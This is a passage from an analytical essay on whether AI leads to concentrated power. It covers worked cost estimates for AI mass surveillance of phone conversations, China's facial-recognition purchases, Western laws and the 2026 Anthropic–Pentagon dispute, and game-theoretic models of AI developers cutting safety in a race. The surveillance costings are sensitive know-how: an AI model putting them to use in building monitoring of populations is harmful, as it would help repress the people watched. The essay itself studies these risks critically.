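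Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. It was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when companies found large oil fields there in 1969. It taxes oil profits at 78% and saves the proceeds in a fund worth about $2 trillion, or about $360,000 per person. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund each year. This suggests that institutions matter more than the source of the money, and the rich democracies that lead in AI would start out more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea.

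Norway had two advantages that these countries may lack. Its oil lay under its own seabed, so companies had to accept the tax or give up the oil, whereas an AI company can build its next data centre elsewhere. And most Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so the state still depended on them. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can share out a windfall, but not that democracy survives when most people's labour has lost its value.

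Retired people are a closer comparison. The economy depends little on their labour, but the United States paid them and other beneficiaries about $1.44 trillion in Social Security in 2025, nearly 5% of GDP. The Congressional Research Service calculates that this kept 28.8 million people out of poverty. Pensioners receive the money because they vote, they feel they have earned it, and their children would otherwise have to support them. People displaced by AI could also vote and would probably feel they had earned support, but they would have fewer relatives earning wages. Children, who can't vote, lost their enlarged tax credit after one year, even though it had helped bring child poverty to a record low.

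So the intelligence curse is a real danger, but it isn't inevitable. It is weakest in the early years, when firms still need most workers, and grows as labour loses its value. If voters win a legal claim to income or shares early, defending it later would be easier than trying to win it then, for the same reason that politicians rarely dare to cut pensions. But people can defend it only if they are free to organise and to vote a government out.

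## Does powerful AI lead to mass surveillance?

A government that can watch everyone can find its opponents before they organise. Collecting the data is already cheap, because phones, cameras and bank cards record much of daily life. The difficulty used to be finding enough people to read, listen and match records, but AI can now do most of this work. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 citizens, along with well over 100,000 informants. Even so, it could listen to only a small share of the country's phone calls.

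### The cost of listening to everyone

Suppose a security agency has recordings of one million ten-minute conversations. An employee takes 12 minutes to listen to one and write a note, works 1,800 hours a year and costs $40 an hour. Software transcribes speech for 0.3 cents a minute. A language model then reads each transcript, about 2,000 tokens long, at $1 per million tokens, and writes a 200-token summary at $5 per million. These prices are round numbers for illustration.

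The AI will make mistakes, so suppose also that it flags 90 of the 100 conversations that matter, along with 1% of the harmless ones. Employees could then check only the roughly 10,100 flagged conversations.

| | People listen to everything | AI listens to everything | AI listens, people check what it flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff hours | 200,000 | 0 | About 2,000 |
| Full-time employees | 111 | 0 | About 1 |
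| Labour cost | $8 million | $0 | About $81,000 |
| Computing cost | $0 | $33,000 | $33,000 |

The computing for AI to monitor a conversation costs about 3 cents, compared with $8 for a human listener. Checking the conversations the AI flags costs more than twice as much as the computing, and more than 99% of them are harmless. A government that has to justify its arrests in court needs to pay for those checks, but one that mainly wants to frighten people can skip them, because wrongful arrests also spread fear.

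At the same prices, transcribing and reading half an hour of talk a day from each of 340 million Americans would cost about $12 billion a year, compared with the roughly $100 billion the United States already spends each year on intelligence. Using human listeners instead would take about 41 million people, nearly a quarter of the labour force. Even with AI, checking the flagged conversations would take about 400,000 people. Mistakes therefore limit mass surveillance much more than computing costs do, and better models make fewer mistakes. The estimate leaves out the microphones, which would be a significant expense for conversations that don't take place over a phone or computer.

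Amodei thinks AI would also free autocrats from needing many people's cooperation. Today they need people to carry out their orders, and there are often limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. In October 1989, for example, police and soldiers in Leipzig held back when about 70,000 protesters marched through the city. An AI system refuses an order only if its developer built it to. But AI surveillance can't arrest anyone, so an autocrat would still need loyal police until machines could replace them too. This is one reason Amodei also worries about autonomous weapons.

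He makes a similar argument about democracies. Their safeguards against turning the security services on the public depend partly on how many people would have to take part, since any of them might object or talk to a journalist. If a handful of people can run the whole system, fewer can object.

### Why a government would want it

Low costs make mass surveillance possible, but someone also has to want it. Gawdat thinks powerful people will, because they will fear small groups armed with cheap drones and AI. In The Singju Post's transcript, he also expects technology companies that get the most capable AI to try to stop anyone else from getting it, and people who don't comply to lose privileges. As an early sign, he says that his bank blocks his account every six weeks or so and asks for another document because of his ethnic origin. Blocking an account doesn't require powerful AI, but the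 anecdote shows how an institution can put pressure on someone without sending the police.

Fear has produced mass surveillance in a democracy before. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US National Security Agency secretly began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including who called whom and for how long. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress voted to end it in 2015.

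The programme supports Gawdat's account of the motive, and it lasted 14 years, about as long as the entire dystopian period he predicts. But it ended because someone leaked it, an independent board examined it and legislators voted against it, and his forecast barely allows for any of these.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps a government keep control comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of about 3 million government purchases. It identified which of these purchases were contracts between facial-recognition firms and police or other security agencies. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

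They first tested whether unrest leads to purchases of surveillance technology. When a prefecture (a level of government below the province) had about 18 more incidents of unrest, or one standard deviation, its security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more contracts for facial-recognition AI in the next quarter, or 0.20 standard deviations. The average was 1.7 contracts per quarter. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

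Places with more unrest may differ in other ways, such as growing faster, so the researchers also estimated the effect using only the unrest that local weather could predict. This assumes that a thunderstorm affects whether people protest but has no other important link to what the police buy months later. The estimated effect then rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations, which suggests that unrest causes the purchases.

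It is harder to test whether the AI works. Agencies buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protests. Beraja and colleagues instead compared places with more and less AI by how much unrest rose when the weather favoured it. An extra standard deviation of past AI purchases weakened the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, and a similar increase in the combination of AI and cameras weakened it by more than half. Cameras alone didn't effectively reduce unrest, as one would expect if the difficulty lies in reviewing footage rather than recording it.

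AI bought by schools, hospitals and other civilian bodies made no clear difference either. This makes it less likely that the result simply reflects well-run local governments that like technology. Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks, so the software seems to have replaced some patrol officers.

The evidence that AI suppresses unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads to purchases. In the simplest version of the test, the reduction of a quarter is significant only at the 10% level, though it reaches the 5% level once the researchers account for differences in population. They also don't believe AI is the main source of China's political stability. In November 2022, after the period they studied, protests against Covid restrictions spread to many Chinese cities despite the cameras, and the government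 dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Police then used phone data and cameras to trace some protesters.

Chinese officials wanted to suppress unrest long before they had facial recognition, so this is evidence that AI strengthens a government's existing aims, not that it would give a different government the same aims. The purchases still affect other countries by helping the industry grow. Two years after winning a first security contract that followed unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software than it otherwise would have. Such contracts also roughly tripled the chance that a firm began exporting.

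### How democracies use similar tools

The European Union has the strictest general law. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Even in these cases, national law must allow the use and a court or independent authority must approve it, though in an emergency police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. The Act also bans companies and governments from building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras.

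The Act doesn't apply to AI that governments use only for defence or national security, which is where a government would most likely put a mass surveillance programme. It also lets police search recorded footage under weaker rules for "high-risk" systems. Those rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027. That leaves the outright bans in force in 2026 without many of the other safeguards.

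Hungary soon tested the bans. In March 2025 its parliament outlawed the Budapest Pride march and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Critics argued that this broke the AI Act because attending a march is not a serious crime. More than 100,000 people marched anyway, and the police later said they wouldn't take action against them. The size of the crowd probably protected the marchers at least as much as the Act did.

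Britain has gone further with live facial recognition and has less law to control it. When the government began consulting on a dedicated law in December 2025, police were still relying on common law, data protection rules and human rights law. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police were using the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces and made 962 arrests, or one for every 3,300 faces. It counted ten false alerts. In January 2026 the government said it would increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50.

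The British system compares every passing face with a list of wanted people and deletes the faces that don't match. Because it scans everyone to find named suspects, it falls somewhere between ordinary policing and mass surveillance. It would become mass surveillance if the police kept the unmatched faces or added peaceful protesters to the list. They could do either without new equipment, so the rules on storage and watchlists matter more than the number of camera vans.

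In the United States, San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and more than a dozen cities followed. Police have found ways around some of these laws. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that police in New Orleans had received live alerts from a private camera network for two years, despite a city ordinance that restricted facial recognition.

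City bans on facial recognition don't bind federal agencies. Immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces. According to a Homeland Security document that the news site 404 Media obtained in 2025, people can't refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens.

Amodei thinks the government could probably also record all conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, because the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches generally doesn't cover what people do in full view of others. AI could then transcribe the recordings and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. Amodei would support new legislation against this, or perhaps a constitutional amendment.

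The courts may be more protective than he fears. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant for a week of someone's phone location records, even though other people could have seen many of those movements. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore programme that filmed most of the city from the air. Both courts recognised that a long record of someone's movements reveals far more than a single sighting. The same reasoning could apply to conversations, but no court has settled this.

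Federal agencies can also avoid the warrant requirement by buying location records from data brokers. In 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to ban such purchases without a warrant, but the Senate never voted on the bill. The ban came close to passing, so it was surely a realistic option.

Democracies could all buy surveillance tools like China's, but they use them very differently from China and from one another. This is good evidence that the technology alone doesn't determine how much surveillance people live under. Since 2025, however, Britain and the US federal government have expanded their use of facial recognition faster than their legislatures have regulated it.

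### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a public dispute arose over what surveillance is legal in the United States. In January the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, adopted an AI strategy that requires "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services (Defense One, 2026). Anthropic's contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept the new terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

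Amodei refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. If some of it was still legal, he wrote, that was only because the law hadn't caught up with AI. His example was the purchase of records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. Each record may be harmless, but AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic that described how much data the Department and other agencies collect.

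The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, argued that authority over military operations belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company".

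The two sides were partly arguing about different things. US law has no general definition of mass surveillance. If agencies can legally buy location records and have AI analyse them, the Department could do so under an "any lawful use" contract and truthfully say it did nothing illegal. But the dispute was over what a contract would permit, and doesn't show that the Department was planning such a programme.

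The Department had a reasonable point about who should decide, since voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and a supplier can change its terms. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic had already loosened some of its terms for national security work, though it kept these two limits. The Department's point was weaker because Congress hadn't decided how agencies may use AI on the data they buy. The practical choice was therefore between a company's rule and the Department's own reading of older laws.

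The government did more than choose another supplier. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before applied to an American company, according to Amodei. The Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, barred its contractors from using Claude on Department work, and ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. It had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its limits. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

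Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, under different statutes, and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had violated administrative law and the company's rights to free speech and due process. According to MeriTalk, she accepted that the Department could choose its own suppliers. But she found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Fortune, 2026).

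In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Department, holding that it had "ample support" for its view that using Claude posed a national security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. The rulings concern how the government treated a supplier, so they don't settle how much domestic surveillance the law allows.

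Meanwhile, the Department found other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the Department's plan to complete the switch within weeks. *AI AND THE DOD* (Levin) lists eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, that have agreed to provide AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI said its agreement rules out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, though it ties that limit to existing law. Anthropic's refusal drew attention to a gap in the law, but Anthropic couldn't close it alone while the Department was free to buy from others.

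### Could preventing a catastrophe require watching everyone?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom raises the possibility that good governance might itself require mass surveillance, in which case filling gaps in the law would not prevent it. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one mostly through luck.

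His best-known example is "easy nukes". Nuclear bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose physicists had discovered instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current. Sooner or later, people would destroy cities this way.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves.

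A little arithmetic shows why small numbers of dangerous people matter. If *N* people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent chance *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If a million people each independently have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. Ordinary policing mostly punishes people after a crime, so it is of little use if the first crime is a catastrophe.

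Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much stronger preventive policing and effective global governance. For a case like easy nukes, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the feeds, and human officers respond to anything suspicious. He warns that such a system could help a tyrant, and he doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true. But if it is true, even well-meaning governments would have a reason to watch everyone, and the surveillance half of a dystopian transition could be close to necessary even without the fearful rulers Gawdat describes.

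Limiting access to the dangerous technology may work better than watching everyone. In the example above, monitoring that stops 99% of attempts would cut the annual risk from 63% to about 1%, which is still a 39% risk over 50 years. Controls on materials or equipment that reduce the number of capable people from a million to a thousand would cut the annual risk to 0.1%, or about 5% over 50 years, without general surveillance.

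Access controls need a bottleneck, meaning a scarce ingredient or service that authorities can guard. Nuclear inspectors track uranium, DNA synthesis companies can screen orders, and AI developers can check who is using their most dangerous capabilities. Bostrom chose the example of easy nukes because the ingredients are everywhere, so access controls would fail. Controls on AI would also weaken once anyone could download a model as capable as the restricted ones. The case for universal monitoring therefore requires a technology that is catastrophic, within reach of many people and without a usable bottleneck. Nobody has shown that such a technology exists, but it can't be ruled out.

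Monitoring could also reveal much less than Bostrom's panopticon does. In a 2018 talk on the future of surveillance, the researcher Ben Garfinkel cited the bomb-sniffing dog, which detects explosives without revealing anything else in a bag. AI could work similarly, checking data for one danger and deleting everything else before any person sees it. This is an advantage over human listeners, who can't choose to forget what they hear. The weakness is that software is easier to redirect than a dog, so whoever controls it could make it look for dissidents instead.

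Universal monitoring also creates the danger that someone will take over the system and use it for repression. If the chance of this were 1% each year, it would be about 39% over 50 years, the same as the remaining risk of catastrophe in the example. The repression could also be very hard to reverse. Governments that need to monitor a specific danger could reduce this risk by requiring warrants, keeping logs that outsiders can inspect, and ending the system on a set date unless legislators renew it.

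These safeguards depend on overseers whom the government can't easily remove. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the US oversight board that had examined the phone records programme, which left the board without a quorum.

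## Does competition make unchecked deployment inevitable?

Laws on surveillance and payments to displaced workers would achieve little if competition forced every government and company to abandon them. Gawdat thinks competition is about that strong. The result would be unchecked deployment, the use of AI without binding limits on its risks or harmful uses.

He calls the underlying problem the "first dilemma". In his Info-Tech Research Group interview, he describes it as "a simple prisoner's dilemma", in which people who care about their wealth or power know they will lose it if a competitor leads in AI. So America races China, and Google races OpenAI. If one law firm uses AI, he says, its competitors must do the same or become irrelevant, and he expects generals to reason the same way. In *Scary Smart* he called it the "first inevitable", but "dilemma" is the better word because some prisoner's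 dilemmas can be resolved.

### Two versions of the race

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. The table lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both restrained. Promising to restrain doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

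A small change in the payoffs turns this into what game theorists call an assurance game.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing alone is now worse than restraining together, so A wants to do whatever B does. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when *p* is above 50%. Both developers may still end up racing, but if they trust each other enough to restrain, neither has a reason to start racing.

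The two games are easy to confuse because in both of them everyone would rather restrain together than race together. They differ in whether a developer would still race if it knew its rival had stopped. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked almost this question at Davos in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, he answered, "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both answers describe an assurance game, but a chief executive who planned to race alone might say the same, since he faces no penalty for saying it.

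### What decides which game developers are in

Shared danger can turn the first game into the second. Take the prisoner's dilemma and suppose that if anyone races, there is a chance *d* of a disaster that leaves both developers with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − *d*) on average, which is less than 3 once *d* is above 25%. Beyond that point, restraint pays if the chance that the rival restrains is above

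(1 − *d*) / 3*d*.

If the risk of disaster is 30%, a developer has to be 78% sure that its rival will hold back before it has reason to hold back too. At a 40% risk it has to be 50% sure, and at a 60% risk, 22% sure. These figures assume that two racers are no more dangerous than one. The developers' incentives depend on how large they believe the risk is. Two companies that put it at 5% are in a prisoner's dilemma, and strong evidence that the true figure is 40% would change their incentives without any new law.

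A bigger prize for the winner, by contrast, makes restraint less attractive. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, the risk of disaster would have to exceed 70% before restraint could be the better choice. People who say that the first country to build powerful AI will dominate the world therefore make restraint harder, whether or not they are right.

Repeated play can support restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *w* of another, and that each developer holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. If both hold back, each earns 3 per round. A developer that races first earns 4 in that round and 2 in every later one. Restraint holds if 3/(1 − *w*) is at least 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*), so *w* must be at least 50%. If the other developer takes two rounds to notice, the one that raced first earns 4 twice, and *w* must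 be at least about 71%. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when developers can quickly verify what their rivals are doing. Repetition helps little if one developer can win for good, because there are then no later rounds in which to punish it.

Gawdat cites the atomic bomb as an example of racing out of fear. American scientists believed that Germany was building one, but in 1942 the German army gave up on producing a bomb in time for the war. In an assurance game, a mistaken belief like this is enough to start a race that neither side wants. Correcting the mistake may not end the race. American intelligence officers learned in late 1944 how little the Germans had achieved, but the bomb project continued.

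### How much safety would a race cost?

Real developers can also cut some safeguards and keep others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. It succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

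Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. The teams don't care who wins if *e* is 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if it is 1. When *µ* is high, capability mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so every team chooses that safety level. Similar reasoning gives the other rows of this table, where *k* is *en* − *e* + 1 and *Δ* is the leader's margin over the runner-up.

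| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or 0 if that is negative |
| Only their own, *x* | *x*/*k* | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)*k*) if *µ* < *k*; otherwise *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |
| Everyone's | *Δ*/*e* | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *µ* < *e*; otherwise add (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |

Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2 both choose a safety level of 2/(1 × 2) = 1 if they know nothing about capability, so there is no risk. If each knows only its own capability, *k* is 2, so a team with a capability of 1.8 chooses a safety level of 1.8/2, or 90%, and one with 0.5 chooses 25%. The average risk over all possible winners is 2²/(3 × 2²), or one in three. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster. The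 average risk is then 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or five in twelve.

The same formulas show what happens with less enmity or more teams, keeping *µ* at 2.

| | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information can raise the risk. A team that knows nothing about its own or its rivals' capabilities behaves like an average team, but one that discovers it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualifies this result. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are closely matched and drastically cut safety, but they may also find that they are far apart and compete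 less. In the paper's model, public information is usually less risky than private information, and races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win.

In Armstrong and his co-authors' very simple model, every team chooses once, nobody can react or make a deal, and more safety always means less speed. Even with these assumptions, the model doesn't support the claim that a race must end badly. The risk in the table ranges from 0 to 67%, depending on the number of teams and how much they mind losing. Governments can influence both, for example by encouraging teams to merge or share their discoveries.

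### Rivals who fall behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deploying the most capable version gives a state its best chance of winning, but it also carries the greatest risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too.

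The main worry is a state slightly behind its rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it uses the technology while still behind, and the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and his co-authors compare this laggard to a runner who is behind but close enough to win by cutting a corner.

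Safety research can also backfire. In one of their examples, the two states have low enmity, and the most capable version of the technology has some chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If that chance is above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither state ever deploys that version before mastering the technology. Below about 17%, both always deploy it. Research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, though large enough improvements do reduce the risk.

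Experiments with people give some support to the point about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, though choices also depended on the opponent's earlier moves. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of a game of this kind, designed by Domingos and Han. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, the race lasts nine rounds on average, and a company that makes unsafe moves risks losing everything it has earned. Each company's unsafe moves endanger only its own earnings, so the game leaves out the shared danger that gives rivals a reason to hold back together. Still, people who copy their opponent's behaviour can stay in mutual restraint as well as in a race.

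### When developers can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers the most useful recent model of when companies that care only about profit would voluntarily slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. The paper appeared in September, soon after Amodei publicly called for "pacing the frontier" in this way.

In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of full speed. There is no danger as long as safety research can handle the leading firm's AI. Beyond that point, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective disaster rate, a single number for how dangerous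 it is for both firms to race forever.

| Effective disaster rate | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Both race |
| Between the two limits | Both race, or both keep pace with safety research |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing is possible, and endless racing isn't |

In one of their examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the disaster rate of 0.9 falls between them. For every dollar of initial profit flow, racing forever is worth about $0.34 to each firm, while pacing together from a tie is worth $0.40, or about 16% more. But if a firm has a small lead and its rival will never slow down, the firm gets slightly less by slowing down than by racing, so it races too. This is the assurance game again, and between the two limits the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

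The threat of a future race can keep firms to the agreement. Each firm keeps pace with safety research as long as the other does, and both race forever after a breach. In the middle range, the threat works only if a breach becomes visible quickly enough. Companies often have stronger models in-house than they have released, and the longer they keep these secret, the bigger the lead a firm can build by cheating before anyone notices. This is compatible with the finding that information can raise the risk, because Armstrong and his co-authors consider information about who is stronger, not about who is keeping the agreement. An inspector could in principle check a developer's speed without publishing the developer's results.

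But Fudenberg and Koh also find that if AI is already too far ahead of safety research, the leader never stops, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Restraint that is possible now may therefore not be possible later. *Racing to Ruin* adds the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. If the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection doesn't always help in this model, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

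Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that know the risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three labs and asks why they would race. One reason is the prize, and the other is that each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Gan borrows an illustrative scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the transition from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a common rule limited how much computing power all three labs put into research, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. The prize accounts for roughly 65% of the difference, or 44% if the original risk is 25% instead of 75%.

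Those figures depend heavily on the scenario and are not forecasts. The comparison between policies is more informative. When one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before under the voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, because the accord provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

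### Dafoe's argument from history

The models assume that developers want to win. Dafoe gives a reason to think that whole societies have little choice. Historians who reject technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change, often say that technology only opens a door. Dafoe replied in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that it is "military–economic competition that forces us through".

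His argument relies on selection between societies. A society can ignore a new technology for as long as its neighbours do. But if one society adopts it and gains an advantage, the others must copy it or gradually lose resources to it. They can adapt before losing a war because people anticipate competition and prepare for it, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing aeroplanes.

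Dafoe's main example is Japan. For more than 200 years under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan kept most foreigners out and restricted firearms. Dafoe exaggerates when he says the Japanese lost the technology, since gunsmiths kept making matchlocks, but their weapons did fall far behind Western ones. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to come back with more ships. Within 15 years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn what it could from the West.

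Competition won in the end in this example, but Japan held out for two centuries. As the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out, it could do this because it was an island and hard to invade. Competitive pressure is strong only when the technology gives a real advantage, a rival is willing to use it, and the rival can reach those who decline. Dafoe also says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. His theory is about long periods and whole civilisations. It explains why Japan industrialised, but is little help in predicting what a particular government will do in the next five years, the period that matters for a dystopian transition.

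In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad studied the spread of 20 important technologies, such as railways and telephones, across nearly 160 countries and about 200 years. Countries adopted new technology faster when power was divided among several states than when it was concentrated in a few. This supports Dafoe's mechanism and shows that the pressure to adopt technology varies over time. Milner and Solstad note that governments have often blocked or slowed new technologies to protect established interests, and that they do so more when they feel less threatened. Rivalry between the United States and China probably makes the present a period of strong pressure.

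### Does talk of inevitability make it come true?

Social constructivists, who study how people's choices shape technology, object that Dafoe attributes too much influence to technology itself. They argue that the detailed history of any invention includes people with competing ideas and interests, and many dead ends. Nobody could have known at the start what the bicycle would look like, for example. Some also object on moral grounds, because claiming to have no choice lets people avoid responsibility for what they choose. Applied to AI, the criticism is that describing its arrival as certain discourages citizens from trying to change it.

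Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) make a version of this criticism in *The Stories We Govern By*. They analysed one text from each of three camps: people who fear that AI will kill everyone, people who want to accelerate it, and critics of its present harms. They conclude that all three tend to treat AI's path as fixed, which narrows the policies people consider. Three texts are thin evidence for this, and they can't show any effect on policy. Two of them also don't fit the conclusion very well. In the first camp's text, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for governments to halt or strictly regulate AI development, and in the third, the critics write that people can refuse harmful systems.

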